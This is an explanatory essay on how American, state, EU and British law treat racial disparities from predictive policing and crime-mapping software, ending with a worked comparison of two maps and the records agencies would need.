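A judge or regulator has to decide which disparity matters, who must explain it and what counts as a good explanation, whereas an auditor can publish raw and conditional disparities together and leave the choice to readers. As of late 2026, the US federal government objects to a racial disparity in policing only if someone intended it. British law covers unintended disparities too, and requires police to justify them. The European Union bans certain forecasts about individuals and leaves most crime maps to other laws.

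### Intent and effect in American law

A police chief who sends patrols to an area because its residents are Black discriminates intentionally. If she sends them wherever software predicts burglaries, and most of those places are in Black areas, a legal complaint would have to rest on disparate impact, the unequal effects of a neutral practice.

The US Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court held in 1976. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers recipients of federal funding, has the same limit. But from 1966 the Justice Department's regulations also barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects, according to the department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private citizens could not sue under that part of the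 regulations, so a resident who objected to a crime map's effects could only ask the government to act.

According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a disparate-impact claim generally starts with statistical evidence that a particular policy caused a significant harm to a protected group. For a place-based forecast, a claimant could begin with figures like The Markup's on who lived in the most-targeted areas, but these don't show what officers did there. Some residents want more patrols, so a count of stops and searches would be better evidence of harm.

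The claimant also has to show that the software caused the gap. A department could cite the Los Angeles trial to argue that replacing an analyst's choices with software had changed nothing. The claimant might do better to challenge the wider practice of using past records to decide where to patrol, whether software or an analyst makes the choice.

A department must then justify the disparity by showing that its tool serves a legitimate goal. Preventing burglary is plainly such a goal, and Jabri's estimate that patrols in PredPol boxes reduced serious crime would help a department show that its tool serves it. A department that forecasts drug arrests would struggle, because such a forecast mostly reflects where officers have already searched. Poverty in the flagged areas would support extra patrols only if poor areas have more offences and not just more complete records.

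Even a justified policy can fail if the claimant identifies a less discriminatory way to achieve the same goals. The Indianapolis penalty would be a weak alternative because it made the forecasts much less accurate. Dropping drug offences from the forecast, or telling officers to stay visible instead of searching people, would be much harder for a department to reject.

### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

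On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the attorney general to start repealing the Title VI disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department repealed its own on 10 December 2025, effective immediately and without asking for public comment. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a matching rule on 11 June 2026, and the Harvard program lists the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments as having done the same.

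The Justice Department argues that Congress banned only intentional discrimination, and that liability for unequal effects pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race. It also says that investigators and claimants can still use data on unequal outcomes to help prove intent. The Harvard program replies that claims that require proof of intent may not cover well-meant, neutral policies that perpetuate past discrimination. Crime forecasting closely fits that description, because a model can reproduce years of uneven patrols even if nobody who built, bought or used it meant any harm.

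The practical loss may be smaller than the legal one. The department described its own enforcement of these rules since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic." It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of all kinds for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, but made about 5,900 awards in 2023 alone. Still, a police department that knew it could lose federal money had some reason to check its prediction maps for disparities.

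One federal rule against discriminatory effects survived the December repeal. The Safe Streets Act of 1968 has its own civil rights provision for programmes that receive certain justice grants, and the Office of Justice Programs' *Statutes and Regulations* lists separate regulations for it. The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs* shows that on 17 July 2026 those regulations still barred grant recipients from using methods that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". The executive order tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules, so federal agencies will probably not enforce this one against a police department for now.

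Federal law may now restrict some corrections more than it restricts the racial disparities they are meant to reduce. Under the Justice Department's reasoning, a police force that adopted the Indianapolis method, which relies on data about residents' race, would be using race deliberately. The force would then have to show that it had a compelling reason and used race no more broadly than necessary. Removing drug arrests from what the model predicts, or weighting discovered incidents by patrol time, requires no racial data and should carry much less legal risk.

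### State and city law

Disparate-impact liability survives in some state and local law, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* points out. One of the clearest examples is the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which applies wording much like the deleted federal rule to state and local government and lets the people affected sue. Chicago residents used it to argue that the city's deployment of officers left minority neighbourhoods waiting longer for help after emergency calls, and in 2013 an Illinois appeals court allowed their case to proceed. The law could therefore apply to a forecast that leads police to send too few officers to a neighbourhood, as well as to one that leads them to send too many.

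How long these state laws will last is uncertain. The executive order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides them. Advocates fear that new federal policies will make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

Some legislators are considering rules specific to police technology. On 30 November 2026, New York lawmakers were weighing how much oversight police AI needs (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*). The sponsors of a New Jersey bill want to learn how police use these tools before choosing restrictions (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

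A city can also avoid the question of proof by banning predictive policing. When Santa Cruz did so in 2020, its mayor cited the risk of bias against people of colour, according to Butt (2026) in *Illusion of AI neutrality*. A ban removes the need to measure a gap or decide what to adjust for, but the city also gives up forecasts that might have passed every test.

### The European Union's ban on predicting offenders

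The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and regulators could enforce it from that August. About a year after the ban began, they had announced no enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

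According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, police may not, for example, predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. A tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be illegal. But police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts about a crime, such as evidence that a suspect has tried to buy weapons.

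A developer could try to get around the word "solely" by adding one token factor to a profile, so the Commission expects any extra factor to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Its guidelines are not binding, so courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

The ban covers predictions that someone will offend, so the first version of Chicago's list, which predicted who would be killed, would probably have been legal as designed. Using it to look for suspects, as Chicago officers apparently did, would have been harder to defend.

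Most place-based forecasts fall outside the ban because they do not assess any particular person. The Commission gives the example of a system that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime from past crime rates and street maps, so that police can decide where to patrol. But if the software then uses an area's score to assess someone who lives there, the Commission treats the system as person-based, and the ban may apply.

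This division follows from the ban's purpose, which is to have the authorities judge people by what they have done, and has little to do with whether a forecast is racially fair. Police can stop a resident repeatedly because a forecast marks her area on a map, even though no software has ever scored her individually.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that systems that fall outside the ban count as high-risk, a category with duties such as human oversight. That seems too broad for maps, because the high-risk entry the Commission cites covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also notes that not every AI system in law enforcement is high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

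Crime maps in Europe are therefore regulated mainly by data protection law, police law and each country's rules on discrimination. These laws can limit the use of prediction tools. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a reoffending score, about 44,000 times a year. The justice ministry told the service to change OxRec or stop using it after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and breached privacy law.

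### Indirect discrimination in Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, bans indirect discrimination. This occurs when an organisation applies the same practice to everyone, but the practice puts people of one race (or another protected group) at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". A claimant against a police force has to show the disadvantage but not intent, and the force then has to justify the practice. The force would find this difficult if it had never tested whether its patrols worked or whether a less harmful prediction map would work as well.

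Public bodies also have an equality duty, which requires them to give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when they make decisions. The duty concerns how a police force decides, so a force can breach it even if its software turns out to be fair. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its use of facial recognition because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, and it did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse for not checking.

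Amnesty International assessed British practice against these standards and human rights law in its February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*. It found that at least 33 UK police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive tools, 32 of them for geographic prediction. Amnesty argued that these systems lead to racial profiling because they are trained on records that already reflect it. It called them a flagrant breach of the UK's human rights obligations and demanded a ban.

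One of Amnesty's examples is XCalibre, a Greater Manchester Police unit with a database of supposed gang members. Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech* reports that, in a 2016 study, 89% of the people in the database were from Black and other ethnic minority backgrounds. That is strong evidence of a disparity, though a court would also want to know who was committing the violence and how people came to be on the list. The figure also concerns named individuals, so it is little evidence about the 32 forces' maps. Amnesty's count shows that mapping is common, but showing the racial effect of each map would require separate evidence.

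National Technology News' *UK police accused of using ‘racist’ prediction tools* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers, replied that police use a "wide range of data" to tackle and prevent crime, and defended hot-spot policing. There is good evidence that hot-spot patrols can reduce crime, which supports their aim, but the force would still have to show that its choice of data was proportionate.

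The government has since gone against Amnesty's position. In August 2025 it announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales, due by 2030, that would predict where offences such as knife crime are likely to occur. The map would combine police, council and social services data, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. Using offenders' behaviour could blur the distinction the EU relies on between predictions about places and predictions about people.

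*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes British rules on police AI as mostly voluntary. Police forces do not have to use the government's public register of algorithms, and by 2025 it held only two police entries.

Jorgensen and colleagues also asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics, working in groups, to rate possible uses of AI. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable in specific contexts with rigorous checks, and all four that rated profiling individuals called it unacceptable. The participants' tolerance of mapping is notable because most of them came through networks that work on racial bias in policing, although half were police.

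### Two maps with the same gap

Suppose a city's burglary map and its drug-arrest map each flag boxes that contain 8% of the city's Black residents and 4% of its white residents. Officers stop and search people in both sets of boxes. A local survey finds that Black residents are burgled at twice the rate of white residents and are equally likely to report it, while the two groups use drugs at the same rate. The burglary gap therefore matches a real difference in victimisation, but the drug gap comes mostly from where police have searched.

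| Rule | Burglary map | Drug-arrest map |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, as the government now enforces it | Lawful unless someone intended the gap | Lawful unless someone intended the gap |
| A state law like Illinois's | Probably justified | Probably not justified |
| EU ban on predicting offenders | Does not apply | Does not apply unless software uses the map to score a person |
| British law on indirect discrimination | Probably justified | Hard to justify |
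| British equality duty | Breached if the force never considered the gap | Breached if the force never considered the gap |

American officials who kept using the drug map after seeing the survey would be in a weaker legal position, but they would not necessarily be breaking the law. The Supreme Court has held since 1979 that discriminatory intent means acting because of the harm to a group, and that knowing about the harm is not enough.

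These answers depend on the facts. If Black victims reported burglaries less often than white victims, police using the burglary map would send too few patrols to Black victims' streets, and those victims could have a claim about lost protection. If the city used the drug map only to decide where to offer treatment, the 8% might have the advantage.

### The records an agency would need

These tests are possible only if a department keeps every list of boxes it sent to officers, along with the date, target variable, software version and input data for each.

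It would also need records of what officers did, including vehicle locations and every stop and search, with the person's race and the result, even when officers found nothing. Patrol records as sparse as Plainfield's would not be enough for a claimant to prove that the map caused harm, or for a department to prove that the map prevented crime.

The most useful records for the justification are tests of alternatives, such as how many burglaries the department would have predicted using a simple count of past crimes, and where it would have sent patrols. A department also needs outside evidence, such as a victim survey, because police records don't show which crimes are missing from them. Minutes and emails from when officials chose the target would show what they knew and why they chose it, which matters for both American intent claims and the British equality duty.

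American grant recipients already have some of these obligations. The Justice Department kept its rule that they should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from federally funded programmes, and the Safe Streets regulations require them to keep any records officials request to check for discrimination. But vendors own many of the records that forecasts produce, so a police department should secure access to them in its contract, in case the vendor closes or changes hands, as PredPol did.
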